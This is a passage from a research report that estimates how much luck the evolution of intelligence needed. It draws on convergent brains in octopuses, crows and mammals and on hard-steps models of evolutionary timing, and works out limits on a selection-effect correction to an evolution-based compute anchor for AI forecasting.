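Animals are also part of one another's environment. In 1972 the zoologist Andrew Packard published a comparison of cephalopods and fish. According to *Fish vs. Cephalopods*, a course page at the California Institute of Technology, he argued forcefully that the two groups became alike because they competed for the same resources. Both include fast, active hunters with good eyes, and each eats the other. On this account, intelligent fish helped drive the evolution of intelligence in cephalopods.

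The mammal fossils suggest that such pressures can affect brains. In the Paleocene, meat-eating and omnivorous mammals had about the same relative brain size as plant-eaters. All of these groups evolved larger brains in the Eocene, but the increase was greater in meat-eaters and omnivores. Amodio and colleagues' explanation of cephalopod intelligence, that animals without a shell had to outwit their predators, also depends partly on fish.

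If Packard was right, cephalopods are not a fully independent trial. Suppose octopus-like animals evolve on half of all planets that have fish and on none that don't, and fish evolve on only one planet in a million. Observers descended from fish would still find octopuses on their own planet half the time, however unlikely fish were to evolve there. The octopuses would be evidence that a second lineage readily develops a large brain once the first has one, but they would be little evidence about how the first got started.

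It isn't clear how much of the cephalopod brain came from this contest. Some biologists think its basic reorganisation began millions of years before bony fish existed. Even if fish drove the later growth, they only made better brains more useful to cephalopods. A workable design still had to evolve from a mollusc's clusters of neurons. The cephalopod case therefore remains good evidence that large brains are not extremely hard to evolve when natural selection favours them.

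Competition can also have the opposite effect. A successful group may fill the available roles and leave newcomers no chance, as the dinosaurs may have done to mammals. The number of clever lineages on Earth would then understate how easily they evolve. No one knows which effect is larger. Birds and land mammals eat and avoid one another, but nobody has shown that ravens needed clever mammals around them to evolve intelligence, or the reverse.

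If competition of the kind Packard described favoured these lineages, the luck lay in the animals around them rather than in the planet's geology. That should add little to the computation an engineer needs, because the anchor already includes every animal, rivals among them. An engineer can also create rivals with little extra computation by training systems against copies of themselves, as developers of game-playing programs have done. The requirement would rise only if competition works solely between very different kinds of minds, which is possible but has little evidence to support it.

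### Waiting for oxygen

The environment may also have kept large brains from evolving until conditions could support them. The physicist Brandon Carter, who introduced the idea of hard steps in 1983, reasoned that if intelligence usually evolved much faster than a planet's lifetime, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. He could think of no particular reason why our evolution would have been greatly delayed. Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright offer one in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They propose that there may have been no hard steps, and that each major change happened only once the planet had become suitable for it. They call the period in which conditions permit a kind of life its window of habitability.

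Their main example is oxygen. The air contained almost none until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, when oxygen from photosynthetic bacteria began to accumulate. It stabilised near today's level only 420 to 400 million years ago, after about 91% of Earth's history had passed.

| What needed the oxygen | Minimum, as a share of today's level | When the air reliably had enough |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | 0.001–0.4% | By about 2.2 billion years ago |
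| Animals | Perhaps 0.1–1% | Disputed, but not before about 2.2 billion years ago |
| Humans | 53–59% | About 420 to 400 million years ago |
| Fire | 88% | At about the same time |

The figure for humans comes from the highest places where people live permanently. It is a limit for people who already have large brains. Nobody knows how much oxygen the ancestors of crows and octopuses needed to evolve theirs.

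Carter's hard steps are supposed to have happened only once, so Mills and colleagues also have to explain why several major changes look unique. One explanation is that evidence of other cases has disappeared. Plants and algae photosynthesise with structures descended from a bacterium that another cell took in more than a billion years ago, and biologists widely treated this as a unique event. But an amoeba called *Paulinella chromatophora* acquired similar structures from a different bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists know of just three photosynthetic species in its genus, and if these had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them.

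The first lineage to make a change may also prevent others from repeating it, by taking all the available resources or by altering the environment. For instance, early life eventually filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

Their model predicts that several lineages should often change at about the same time. If the obstacle is a lack of oxygen, every lineage that is otherwise ready can take advantage when oxygen rises, whereas a rare mutation may help only the lineage in which it occurs. We would therefore expect separate origins of complex cognition in cephalopods, birds and mammals if oxygen, or some other feature of the planet, had been the main constraint. These origins don't show how many planets ever reach a state that allows complex cognition.

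The timing fits this prediction only loosely. All the large brains discussed here probably evolved within the last tenth of Earth's history, but animals have existed for only a little more than a tenth of it, so some clustering was inevitable. Cephalopod brains probably grew more than 250 million years ago, while corvid brains grew mostly in the last 23 million. If both depended on a rise in oxygen, they followed it after very different delays.

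### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, *Life Without Hard Steps?*. He distinguishes a change that happens once conditions allow it, a process that takes a roughly fixed time, a search that continues until it succeeds, and a one-time chance event that either happens on a planet or never can. Carter's hard steps are long searches. Hanson accepts that we don't know enough to rule out that any particular step on Earth depended on suitable conditions or was a slow process.

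He thinks this fails to explain why the major changes seem to have been spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, at intervals similar to the time that remains. He would regard that spacing as a remarkable coincidence if there were no hard steps. He also argues from the apparent emptiness of the universe, estimating that a civilisation that expands visibly through space appears only about once per million galaxies. If evolution needed no long searches, something else must make such civilisations extremely rare.

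A planet's starting conditions could have favoured all these lineages at once. Mills and colleagues concede that Earth's mass, composition or distance from the Sun might have been unusual, and that on other planets oxygen might rise too late or never. But they expect that, if there were no hard steps of any kind, signs of technology would be common on sufficiently old planets like Earth. Hanson points out that something still ahead of us would then have to explain why expanding civilisations are rare. Mills and colleagues briefly mention that technological species might reliably destroy themselves before they spread, or that an older species might suppress newcomers.

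Hanson's argument from the empty universe works only if advanced civilisations would expand and we would have noticed them. Mills and colleagues say that most people who search for alien signals don't find the silence puzzling, because they have searched so little of the sky. Even if Hanson is right, the silence shows only that great luck was needed at some stage, which could have been before neurons evolved or after crows did. The two accounts can also be combined. Hanson notes that if there was just one long search, Carter's reasoning would apply to the habitable time left after subtracting the waiting.

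Astronomers may eventually be able to test how typical Earth's conditions are. If oxygen usually accumulates on planets like ours, they should find many older planets with oxygen-rich air. If nearly all the inhabited planets they find have little oxygen, Earth's air is probably unusual.

### Conditions an engineer can choose

If Mills and colleagues are right, any luck Earth had was in the planet's conditions. Luck with oxygen could seem to make the evolution anchor far too low. A planet whose air stayed at 10% of our oxygen might have worms for billions of years but never a large brain. Cotra based the anchor on nematodes, and by that measure evolution on such a planet could perform about as much computation as it did on Earth. There might be thousands of these planets for every one like ours.

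An engineer trying to build intelligence would not need to rerun those planets' histories. Computers run on electricity, and the engineer decides how large a network can become. Low oxygen would prevent intelligence from evolving on other planets, but it would not make intelligence any harder to build on a computer. The same is true of temperature and any other condition that matters only because it keeps bodies alive.

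A condition that nobody has recognised would take more computation to reproduce. Suppose success depended on ten unknown features of the environment, each either present or absent, and only one combination worked. Trying all 1,024 combinations with full reruns would take about 10^44 FLOP. The variety of clever animals makes such a strict requirement less likely. Octopuses live on the seabed, dolphins in open water, and elephants and New Caledonian crows on land in very different surroundings. If intelligence had needed a precise combination of local conditions, it would be odd to find it in so many places.

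That leaves conditions common to the whole planet. Those that shaped the problems animals had to solve, such as how often their surroundings changed, are the most likely to matter to an engineer, because a training environment would have to reproduce them.

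## Does the evidence reach as far as human intelligence?

Although crows choose tools for a problem they will face later and elephants wait for a partner before pulling a rope, no animal outside our own line has evolved a language with grammar or a technology that keeps improving from one generation to the next. The separate origins of complex cognition therefore give no direct evidence about the last stretch of our evolution, from an ape's abilities to a human's. In the earlier calculation, even a hundred clever lineages did not lower the credence that the lucky step came after crow-level minds evolved.

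Researchers disagree about what other animals lack. Morgan and Feldman (2025), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, point out that some animal traditions also build up over generations. A young leafcutter ant queen, for example, starts a new colony with a piece of her mother's fungus, so these ants have been inheriting and changing a crop for millions of years. Morgan and Feldman argue that such traditions eventually reach a limit, while human ones can keep growing in any direction.

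### Lineweaver's objection

The astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver defines human-like intelligence as the ability to build and operate a radio telescope, because that is the kind we could detect on other planets. In *Paleontological Tests* (2007), he argues that evolution does not tend towards it. He was answering the radio astronomer Frank Drake, who saw a steady increase in brain size in the fossil record and expected other planets to show the same trend.

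Lineweaver replies that we notice the trend in brains only because we have unusually large ones. An elephant that plotted the relative length of noses over the past 200 million years would find a trend towards trunks, since its ancestors' noses grew longer while most other animals' stayed the same. This is a good argument against a general trend, but intelligence can evolve on a planet without one, since a single lineage is enough.

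Lineweaver also doubts that large brains evolved independently. Animals with eyes shared roughly 3.5 billion years of history before their lineages split about 500 million years ago, so they have evolved separately for only about 12% of the time. Dolphins and humans likewise inherited a head, a small brain and the genes that adjust its growth. He compares these genes to a limited set of switches, which different lineages are bound to flip in similar ways. This matters a great deal for aliens, who would not have inherited the genes, but less for the question of how hard it was to get from an early nervous system to a large brain, which takes the genes as given.

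Lineweaver also argues that complex cognition need not lead to human-like intelligence. Octopuses have been evolving separately from us for about 600 million years, and dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million, yet neither has come close to building a telescope. If human-like intelligence were generally useful, he would also expect it to have evolved several times on separate continents. South America and Australia were both isolated for tens of millions of years, and neither had a species with language until people arrived from elsewhere.

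The absence of human-like intelligence on isolated continents is only weak evidence that it rarely evolves. If an isolated continent with clever mammals takes 200 million years on average to produce human-like intelligence, the chance that it produces none in 40 million years is about 82%. Since 200 million years is short for a planet that stays habitable for billions, we would expect this absence even if human-like intelligence evolves on nearly every planet like Earth. The continents do count against the idea that it evolves quickly wherever there are clever animals.

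### Would the first technological species prevent a second?

Shulman and Bostrom give another reason not to infer much from the fact that humans are the only technological species on Earth. Humans have driven many species extinct, including all our closest relatives, and have taken the role of dominant tool-user. If the first technological species on a planet usually does the same, most civilisations will find no equals on their planet, even where technological species evolve easily.

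A rough calculation supports them. If new technological species would appear about once every ten million years when nothing stopped them, the chance that a second one would have appeared in the roughly 300,000 years since ours did is only about 3%. Even at one every million years, it would be about 26%. We would probably be the only such species so far even if we had not prevented others from evolving, and any that might have followed us has little chance while we are here.

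Lineweaver concedes a similar point about heads. He takes their single origin as a sign that they are a fluke, but allows that animals with heads could have kept heads from evolving again, which would be difficult to establish.

This explains why no species reached human intelligence after us. A similar explanation covers why we see none that reached it before us, although dolphins and parrots had tens of millions of years to do so. If a species of parrot had built cities ten million years ago, humans would probably not have evolved, and the parrots would be the ones asking why no other species had done the same. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to estimating the risk of disasters that would have killed all humans. We can't estimate that risk by counting such disasters in our past, because we would not be here if one had happened.

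Pre-emption does not cover every case. A marine species with a human-like language but no tools could have lived for ages without preventing our evolution, and as far as anyone knows none did. Shulman and Bostrom note that an intelligent species might leave room for others if it could not manipulate its surroundings well enough to develop technology, and that most of the clever animals on their list, apart from whales and dolphins, can use tools. The absence of a marine species with language is some evidence that language is not easy to evolve, at least in the sea. On land, pre-emption makes the absence of other species with human-like intelligence nearly uninformative, but it doesn't show that human intelligence was likely to evolve.

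### More neurons or a new ability?

Whether the last stretch of evolution leading to human intelligence needed luck depends partly on what changed during it. One view is that humans have an ordinary primate brain with more neurons. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) argues that we have about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of that size. A rodent's brain would need to weigh about 35 kilograms to hold as many. On this view, our ancestors had already inherited a way of fitting many neurons into a brain, and mainly needed enough food to run a larger one. Herculano-Houzel thinks cooking provided the extra energy.

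*No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons in primate and human evolution* (Gabi et al., 2016) found that the prefrontal cortex, long credited with our planning and judgement, holds about 8% of cortical neurons in humans, as it does in other primates. Fossil evidence in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel et al., 2024) suggests that brains grew gradually within species of our lineage, rather than mainly in jumps when a new species appeared.

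Small genetic changes may have helped human brains grow larger. In *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis*, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced a short stretch of mouse DNA that regulates brain growth with the human version. The mice grew larger brains with more neurons in the cortex. If a change this small can enlarge a brain, human brain growth may not have needed much luck, though nobody has shown that these mice are more intelligent.

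But the number of neurons cannot be the whole explanation. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen et al., 2014) estimates that a long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice Herculano-Houzel's figure for humans. She disputes this estimate because the whale's relatives on land suggest a far smaller number, and the two teams used different counting methods. The human brain has also changed in ways other than size. *A general principle of neuronal evolution reveals a human-accelerated neuron type* (Starr and Fraser, 2025) reports that gene activity in one of the most common types of neuron in the cortex changed unusually fast in our lineage compared with other apes.

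The opposing view is that our ancestors acquired an ability that other animals lack. In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) proposed that this ability was reasoning about relations between relations. Many animals can perceive that two things look the same. Penn and colleagues argued that only humans grasp that one pair of things is related in the same way as another pair, whatever the things are, and that this ability underlies analogy, grammar and our understanding of hidden causes.

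In a common test, an animal sees a pair of identical shapes and must choose another identical pair over a mismatched one. *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning* (Smirnova et al., 2015) reports that two hooded crows did this after learning only to match single items. Penn and colleagues had already argued that an animal could pass such tests by noticing how varied each display looks. *Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of "same or different"* (Martinho and Kacelnik, 2016) gives that argument some support. It reports that newly hatched ducklings that had followed a matching pair of objects went on to prefer new matching pairs. Since ducklings have this ability on their first day, it is unlikely to be the one that separates us from crows.

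Two recent experiments with apes are harder to dismiss. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf and colleagues (2025) gave chimpanzees clues about which of two boxes held food. The animals changed their choice when they got a stronger clue for the other box. They also responded to learning that an earlier clue was misleading, such as when a stone had made the rattling sound, which suggests that they could weigh evidence about evidence. In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language-trained bonobo*, Bastos and Krupenye (2026) pretended to pour juice into two cups and then to empty one. When asked where the juice was, Kanzi pointed to the other cup about two thirds of the time. He was a single animal who had spent his life among people, so his success shows what a bonobo's brain can do with unusual training but doesn't tell us what wild bonobos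 do.

Johan Lind, whose learning model reproduced the ravens' apparent planning, has helped to develop a simpler proposal, that humans remember the order of events and other animals barely do. *Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) collects 108 experiments on birds and mammals. The animals often confused a red light followed by a green one with green followed by red, even after thousands of trials, whereas people learn such tasks within tens of trials. Grammar, recipes and most complicated tools depend on order, so a species without this memory would find all of them hard to learn.

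The experiments in that collection did not include the great apes, our closest relatives. Lind and colleagues (2023) tested them in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*. Bonobos did not learn to distinguish two orders of the same two stimuli in more than 2,000 trials, whereas people solved the task almost at once. This is the most specific evidence for a new ability, but it involves few animals and one kind of task, and the bonobos may not have been interested in lights on a screen.

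Some results seem to show elements of human grammar in other animals. Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Recursive Sequence Generation in Crows*, trained two carrion crows to peck brackets in a nested order, with one pair inside another, and the birds applied the pattern to new brackets. But the crows could see all the brackets at once, so they did not have to remember a sequence they had been shown. Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, found that wild bonobos combine two calls so that one modifies the meaning of the other. That resembles a small piece of grammar, but it is still far from a sentence, whose meaning depends on the order of many words.

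Other components of language have evolved more than once. Songbirds, parrots and whales all learn their songs from other members of their species, while apes do very little vocal learning. Arnon and colleagues (2025) report in *Whale song shows language-like statistical structure* that humpback songs contain recurring units whose frequencies follow the same uneven pattern as those of words, though nobody knows whether the units mean anything. Convergence is therefore some evidence that the components of language were not a lucky accident, but it is no evidence about their combination.

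Neither view of the human brain settles how lucky we were. A larger brain might need rare circumstances to supply its energy, and a new ability might be one easy mutation away. The new ability would be hard to evolve if it needed several changes that are useless separately. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) raises this possibility for language. If grammar appeared only after a particular combination of neutral genetic variants had spread, natural selection could not have guided our ancestors towards it. The paper also cites researchers who think that language evolved gradually, as eyes did, because each improvement was useful. The gradual growth of the brain fits gradual evolution of language better, but language leaves no fossils, and it could have appeared suddenly in a brain that had been growing for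 other reasons.

### Could a crow's brain grow into something like ours?

The evidence about crows and octopuses bears on the final step to human intelligence only if their kinds of brain could be developed further. Shulman and Bostrom call this the question of scalability. They compare it to chess programs, which outplay people but use methods that do not carry over easily to other tasks. An octopus or a crow might likewise have a cognitive design that works well up to a point but cannot be developed beyond it.

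The number of neurons does not obviously prevent birds from reaching human intelligence. If a raven's brain were scaled up to 200 grams at the same neuron density, its pallium would have as many neurons as a human cortex, and a flightless bird could easily carry a brain of that weight. However, the ostrich's sparsely packed brain suggests that neuron density may fall as bird brains get larger, and more neurons would not necessarily produce a mind like ours.

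Octopuses face a physical limit as well. In vertebrates, the fibres that connect neurons have a fatty coating called myelin, which speeds up signals. Cephalopod fibres lack it, so a squid can send fast signals only through very thick fibres. Without myelin, the fibres in a brain the size of ours would either take up a great deal of space or carry signals slowly. An octopus's short, solitary life would also limit the benefit of a larger brain.

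These arguments are about particular animals, and nobody has tested how intelligent an animal of either design could become. They mean that a raven's success is stronger evidence about the route to human intelligence than an octopus's, though both are weak evidence.

### Why hard steps come out evenly spaced

Another line of evidence does reach the last few million years, because it uses dates instead of other animals. It starts from the locks described earlier. In the version Shulman and Bostrom quote from Hanson's *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998), the five locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open on average. Among the few people who open them all within an hour, the two easiest locks take about their usual time. The three hard ones take roughly a quarter of an hour each, leaving about the same amount of time at the end.

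The reason is that a lock with an average time of 100 hours is almost equally likely to open in any minute of the hour. Among people who succeed, the opening times of three hard locks are therefore like three pins dropped at random on a ruler and assigned to the locks from left to right. The pins divide the ruler into four gaps, and no gap tends to be longer than another, so each averages a quarter of the ruler's length. Making a lock a thousand times harder reduces the number of people who succeed, but it hardly changes when the locks open for those who do.

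If *n* hard steps led to human intelligence on a planet that stays habitable for a time *T*, they should divide that time into *n* + 1 gaps with an average length of *T*/(*n* + 1). The habitable time remaining is one of these gaps, so it can be used to estimate *n*. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses a habitable period of 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain. Dividing 5.4 by 1.1 and subtracting one gives about 3.9 hard steps. The same calculation with the roughly 0.4 billion years that life took to appear gives 12.5, and the paper settles on a middle estimate of at least 6. Watson's (2008) best guess is about four. Five is a reasonable figure to work with.

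The same picture gives the chance that a particular gap is no longer than some time *x*. The gap before the first pin is longer than *x* only if all *n* pins land beyond that point, which has a probability of (1 − *x*/*T*)^*n*. Every gap has the same distribution, so for each of them

P(gap ≤ *x*) = 1 − (1 − *x*/*T*)^*n*

With five hard steps and a habitable period of 5.5 billion years, the chance that a given hard step took no longer than the 6 million years since our split from chimpanzees is

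1 − (1 − 0.006/5.5)^5 = 0.0054, or about 0.5%

The figure is 41.5% for the 560 million years since our common ancestor with octopuses. The result for the short period doesn't depend much on the number of hard steps, ranging from 0.3% with three to 1% with nine.

If the change from ape to human had been extremely unlikely, we would expect it to have taken hundreds of millions of years on any planet where it happened, but it seems to have taken a few million. Shulman and Bostrom conclude with high confidence that at most one hard step has occurred since the split from chimpanzees. Shulman extends this conclusion in his slides to the whole period since the first primates.

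### When did the wait begin?

Shulman and Bostrom allow one hard step, rather than none, because the formula measures how long a step took after its prerequisites were in place. A step completed 200,000 years ago may have been possible for half a billion years before that. The gap must be less than 6 million years only if the step could not have happened earlier, or if two hard steps fell within the period.

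This explains how Brandon Carter could accept the same mathematics and still count human intelligence as a hard step. Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) lists six hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, complex cells, sexual reproduction, large animals and our own emergence. The known dates of these steps are 0.6 to 1.3 billion years apart, which fits the prediction of even spacing fairly well. But Carter assumes that the final step is the evolution of our large brains. He measures the wait for it from the first large animals, about 600 million years ago, and a gap of that length is quite ordinary under the formula.

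Snyder-Beattie and colleagues start the wait for intelligence even earlier. In their longest version, the step before intelligence is sexual reproduction, dated to about 1.2 billion years ago. They allow the expected time of each step to be anything from 10^−14 to 10^10 billion years, with every factor of ten equally likely beforehand. They update these probabilities using the fossil dates, correcting for the fact that we could only have observed successes. The dates are strong evidence against very fast steps, but not against extremely slow ones. With four steps, combinations that would produce intelligence on more than one planet in a hundred have a total probability of only 0.03%.

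Being on a list of hard steps is weak evidence that a step was hard. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, which proposes that the major changes happened only once the environment allowed them, notes that every list it surveyed includes the origin of our species, and that there are anthropological grounds for questioning how unique humans are. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose intelligence partly because nobody knows how often it evolves. Their method shows what the dates imply for a step with a given starting point, which comes from the biology.

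Applying their credences to different starting points shows how much this choice matters. They begin with about 39% credence that the step to human intelligence was hard, meaning its expected wait exceeds 5.5 billion years. The table assumes four other hard steps.

| When the step to human intelligence became possible | Chance that a hard step takes no longer | Credence that it was hard, after starting at 39% |
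|---|---|---|
| 6 million years ago | 0.5% | 10% |
| 40 million years ago | 3.6% | 41% |
| 100 million years ago | 8.8% | 61% |
| 560 million years ago | 41.5% | 86% |

The credence in the first row is much higher than 0.5% because Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allow such a wide range of expected times. Under many of the easy possibilities, the step would have finished in far less than 6 million years, so they don't fit the dates either. If we ruled out expected waits of more than 1,000 billion years, the starting credence would be 13%. It would fall to about 3% with a start 6 million years ago and rise to about 61% with a start 560 million years ago.

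Which of these rows applies depends on what human intelligence required. If it required an ape's hands, social life and large primate brain, the wait for it began within roughly the last 20 million years, and the timing is good evidence that the step was easy. If any clever animal could have taken that step, the wait began with the first clever animal. Dolphins' ancestors may have had large brains about 35 million years ago, and cephalopods probably had enlarged brains more than 200 million years before that.

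Convergence and timing are therefore hard to combine as evidence that human intelligence was likely to evolve. The more lineages that reached a crow's level long ago, and the more readily a crow's kind of brain could lead to ours, the longer the last step seems to have taken. If crows are good models of our ancestors, the last step cannot be timed from our split with chimpanzees. If only primate brains could be extended to human intelligence, the step began later and looks easy, but then crows and octopuses are poor evidence about how easily such a brain evolves. The later start seems more plausible, because human language and technology grew out of skills and habits that great apes partly have, and no parrot or dolphin is known to have moved in the same direction.

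The formula also assumes that an innovation persists once it has evolved, and that a hard step is equally unlikely every year, even though real conditions change. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried a version in which intelligence could not evolve until vertebrates lived on land, about 340 million years ago, and vertebrates could not live on land until there was enough oxygen. This made faster steps more likely, but more than 60% of the weight remained on rates that would produce intelligence on fewer than one planet in 10^12.

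Timing also can't show whether we were lucky if human intelligence depended on a one-time chance event, which Hanson distinguishes from a long search. Suppose that apes could become human only during one particular change in the African climate, and that they nearly always died out or stayed apes when it came. On the rare planet where they became human, they would do so as quickly as if the step were easy, so the dates would look the same. The main reason to doubt such a step is that Earth has had many clever lineages and many changes of climate, so it would be surprising if the whole planet had only one opportunity.

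## How far does convergence limit the correction to the compute estimate?

If a planet like Earth, with as much time as ours had, produces human-level intelligence with probability *p*, rerunning evolution until it succeeds takes 1/*p* planets on average. The upward correction to the evolution anchor is therefore at most a factor of about 1/*p*, because a failed planet would require about as much computation as Earth did, or less.

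A planet has to pass three stages to succeed, and *p* is the product of their probabilities:

- *a* is the chance that animals evolve a nervous system from which large brains can develop.
- *b* is the chance that some lineage goes on from there to a mind like a crow's or an octopus's.
- *c* is the chance that such a mind leads to human intelligence.

largest correction = 1 / (*a* × *b* × *c*)

If each chance were one in ten, the correction could reach 1,000 and the anchor 10^44 FLOP.

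Separate origins of complex cognition are evidence about *b* only. They leave open the two possibilities that Shulman listed. The early nervous system may have arisen by luck, which would make *a* small, and there may be a hard step beyond crows and chimpanzees, which would make *c* small.

The compute actually needed could be far below this limit. Planets without neurons add nothing to the computation, so *a* matters only if many planets have animals whose nervous systems never lead to intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that the dates of Earth's evolution could not reveal such dead ends. If the first nervous system to appear fills the available niches and blocks better designs, the few planets that start with a good design will have the same timeline as if every design were good. They add that engineers might run into similar dead ends, but are better than evolution at dropping one approach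 and trying another.

The three chances also multiply only if every failure means starting from the beginning. If an engineer saves the simulation at the end of each stage, the total compute is the sum of what each stage takes. Suppose the last stage is the 6 million years since our line split from the chimpanzees'. That is 1% of the anchor's 600 million years, so simulating it once takes about 10^39 FLOP. If the stage succeeds one time in a thousand, repeating it until it works takes about 10^42 FLOP, or ten times the anchor. Restarting from the beginning after each failure would take about a thousand times the anchor.

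### From a count to a limit

The limit on *b* below is this report's own calculation. As before, the number of separate origins on a planet follows a Poisson distribution with an average of *m*. The estimate of *b* is the chance that a planet has at least one origin, 1 − e^(−*m*). The count leaves out our own lineage because the selection effect guaranteed its success.

Many values of *m* could have produced Earth's *k* separate origins, so we need starting credences about *m* to find out which values are plausible. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when little is known, gives each value of *m* a weight proportional to 1/√*m*. Its main attraction is that it yields the same answer whether we describe the unknown as a rate or as an average waiting time. After we observe *k* origins, our credence in *m* follows a gamma distribution with shape *k* + ½. The largest plausible correction uses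 the 2.5th percentile of that distribution as the value of *m*.

With one separate origin, that value is 0.108. A planet would then have a 1 − e^(−0.108) = 10.2% chance of at least one origin, so a simulator would need about ten planets to get one.

| Separate origins (*k*) | Lowest plausible average (*m*) | Chance of at least one origin | Largest plausible correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | 0.05% | about 2,000 |
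| 1 | 0.11 | 10% | 10 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 34% | 3 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 57% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 85% | 1.2 |

The first separate origin lowers the limit on the correction from thousands to ten, and the next two lower it below two. Further origins hardly change the forecast, because its other inputs are uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

No evidence supports the limit of 2,000 for *k* = 0. With no separate origins, only the prior keeps *m* away from zero, and a different prior gives a completely different limit. The next table repeats the calculation with two other priors. A flat prior gives every value of *m* the same weight. A log-uniform prior gives every factor of ten the same weight, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues did for the waiting times of their hard steps.

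| Separate origins (*k*) | Flat prior | Jeffreys prior | Log-uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 2,000 | no limit |
| 1 | 4.6 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The choice of prior barely matters with three origins, but with one it changes the limit by a factor of about nine. Someone who takes extreme luck seriously from the start would defend the log-uniform prior's limit of 40, which is still a small correction next to a million.

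### How many origins for each stretch?

Octopuses, corvids and elephants started from different ancestors, so they provide evidence about different stretches of the route, and we have to count the origins separately for each stretch. Treating them as three cases of the same achievement would be too generous. It would make *k* 3 and the correction for the whole middle stage at most 1.8.

| Stretch | Lineages that crossed it separately | *k* | Largest plausible correction |
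|---|---|---|---|
| From the wormlike ancestor to roughly the abilities of an early land vertebrate | Cephalopods | 1 | 10 |
| From there to roughly the abilities of an early placental mammal | Birds | 1 | 10 |
| From there to roughly the abilities of an ape | Birds, elephants, dolphins | 3 | 1.8 |

Multiplying the three limits gives 180, but a correction that large would require *m* to be near the bottom of its plausible range on all three stretches at once. If we instead combine the three distributions and again find the point with 2.5% of our credence beyond it, the largest plausible correction for the middle stage is about 35. The central estimate is between 2 and 3. By this estimate, luck between the first nervous systems and ape-like minds would raise the anchor from 10^41 to at most about 3.5 × 10^42 FLOP.

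The last row counts birds as having crossed a stretch that begins with a mammal's brain, although birds never had one. This is reasonable if the comparison is of abilities rather than anatomy. Leaving birds out of that row would be stricter, and would lower *k* to 2 and raise the row's limit to 3. The weak points are the two rows that each depend on a single lineage.

### When a lineage does not count

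The formula needs a value for *k*, but whether an animal belongs in the count is a matter of judgement. If Barton and Barrett are right to doubt that octopus cognition works like ours, the count for the earliest stretch falls from one to zero, and the prior then determines the result.

Barton and Barrett's argument matters even if it doesn't convince us. Under the Jeffreys prior, a 10% chance that octopuses should not count raises the limit for the earliest stretch from 10 to about 30, and a 50% chance raises it to about 500. The limit rises this fast because it describes the worst 2.5% of cases, and with even a modest doubt about the octopus, most of those are cases in which nothing has tested the stretch. How much the octopus lowers the limit therefore depends less on the statistics than on how sure we are that its brain is the right kind of example.

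One such doubt is about scalability. The anchor concerns the route to human intelligence, so only brains that could develop further should count towards *k*. Nobody knows whether an octopus's brain could. Ravens are a safer case to count because their brains share more with ours.

Some of that similarity is inherited, so it is not evidence of convergence. If birds and mammals inherited the basic circuit of the neocortex, as Karten thought, the count for building it would fall to zero, though birds would still show that ape-like abilities evolve readily in animals that already have it. The chicken studies make a shared inherited circuit less likely, at least for the excitatory neurons.

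The third row has a different weakness. If birds, elephants and dolphins all owed their large brains to the asteroid that killed the other dinosaurs, they would count as one lucky event instead of three, and the limit for that stretch would rise from 1.8 to 10. Their large brains seem unlikely to have depended entirely on the asteroid, because the largest evolved long after it, so the right figure is probably nearer 1.8.

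Additional lineages could also raise the count. Insects crossed at least part of the earliest stretch, and if bees count alongside octopuses, *k* would be 2 there and the limit would fall to 3. But insects and octopuses may not be independent, in which case they would count as less than two full cases.

### Several successes from one total

Convergence is also a reason to adjust the anchor downwards. Cotra's 10^41 FLOP already includes computation by the ancestors of crows, elephants and dolphins. Complex cognition evolved several times within that total, so each origin took less computation than the whole.

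With three separate origins, plausible values of *m* run from 0.84 to 8.0 per planet, with a mean of 3.5. Dividing 10^41 FLOP by these values gives an average of 1.2 × 10^40 to 1.2 × 10^41 FLOP per origin, or about 3 × 10^40 using the mean. With only one separate origin, the range is much wider, from 2 × 10^40 to 9 × 10^41 FLOP.

An engineer could use this reduction only by simulating part of a planet, such as a third of its animals. That might work, since ravens and elephants evolved with little obvious connection, but it might fail if complex brains evolve only in a large and varied world full of competitors and predators. Even if it works, the reduction applies only to abilities that other lineages also evolved. Earth produced human intelligence once, so we have no basis for saying that one planet's worth of computation would usually produce it more than once.

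For the stretch from early mammals to apes, where *k* is 3, the discount probably outweighs the correction for luck. A forecaster could leave the anchor unchanged there without much error.

### Erdil's range

The selection-effect correction that Ahuja and Schmidt list comes from the researcher Ege Erdil, whose range is zero to six orders of magnitude.

To get the top of his range, Erdil started from Hanson's model of civilisations that expand visibly through space. In its median scenario, only one planet in 10^20 produces such a civilisation, after about six hard steps (plausibly 3 to 12). Multiplying 10^41 by 10^20 would make the anchor useless as an upper bound. Erdil combined the model with a point from AI researcher John Schulman (not Carl Shulman) that many independent runs are worth much less than one run that is longer by the same factor.

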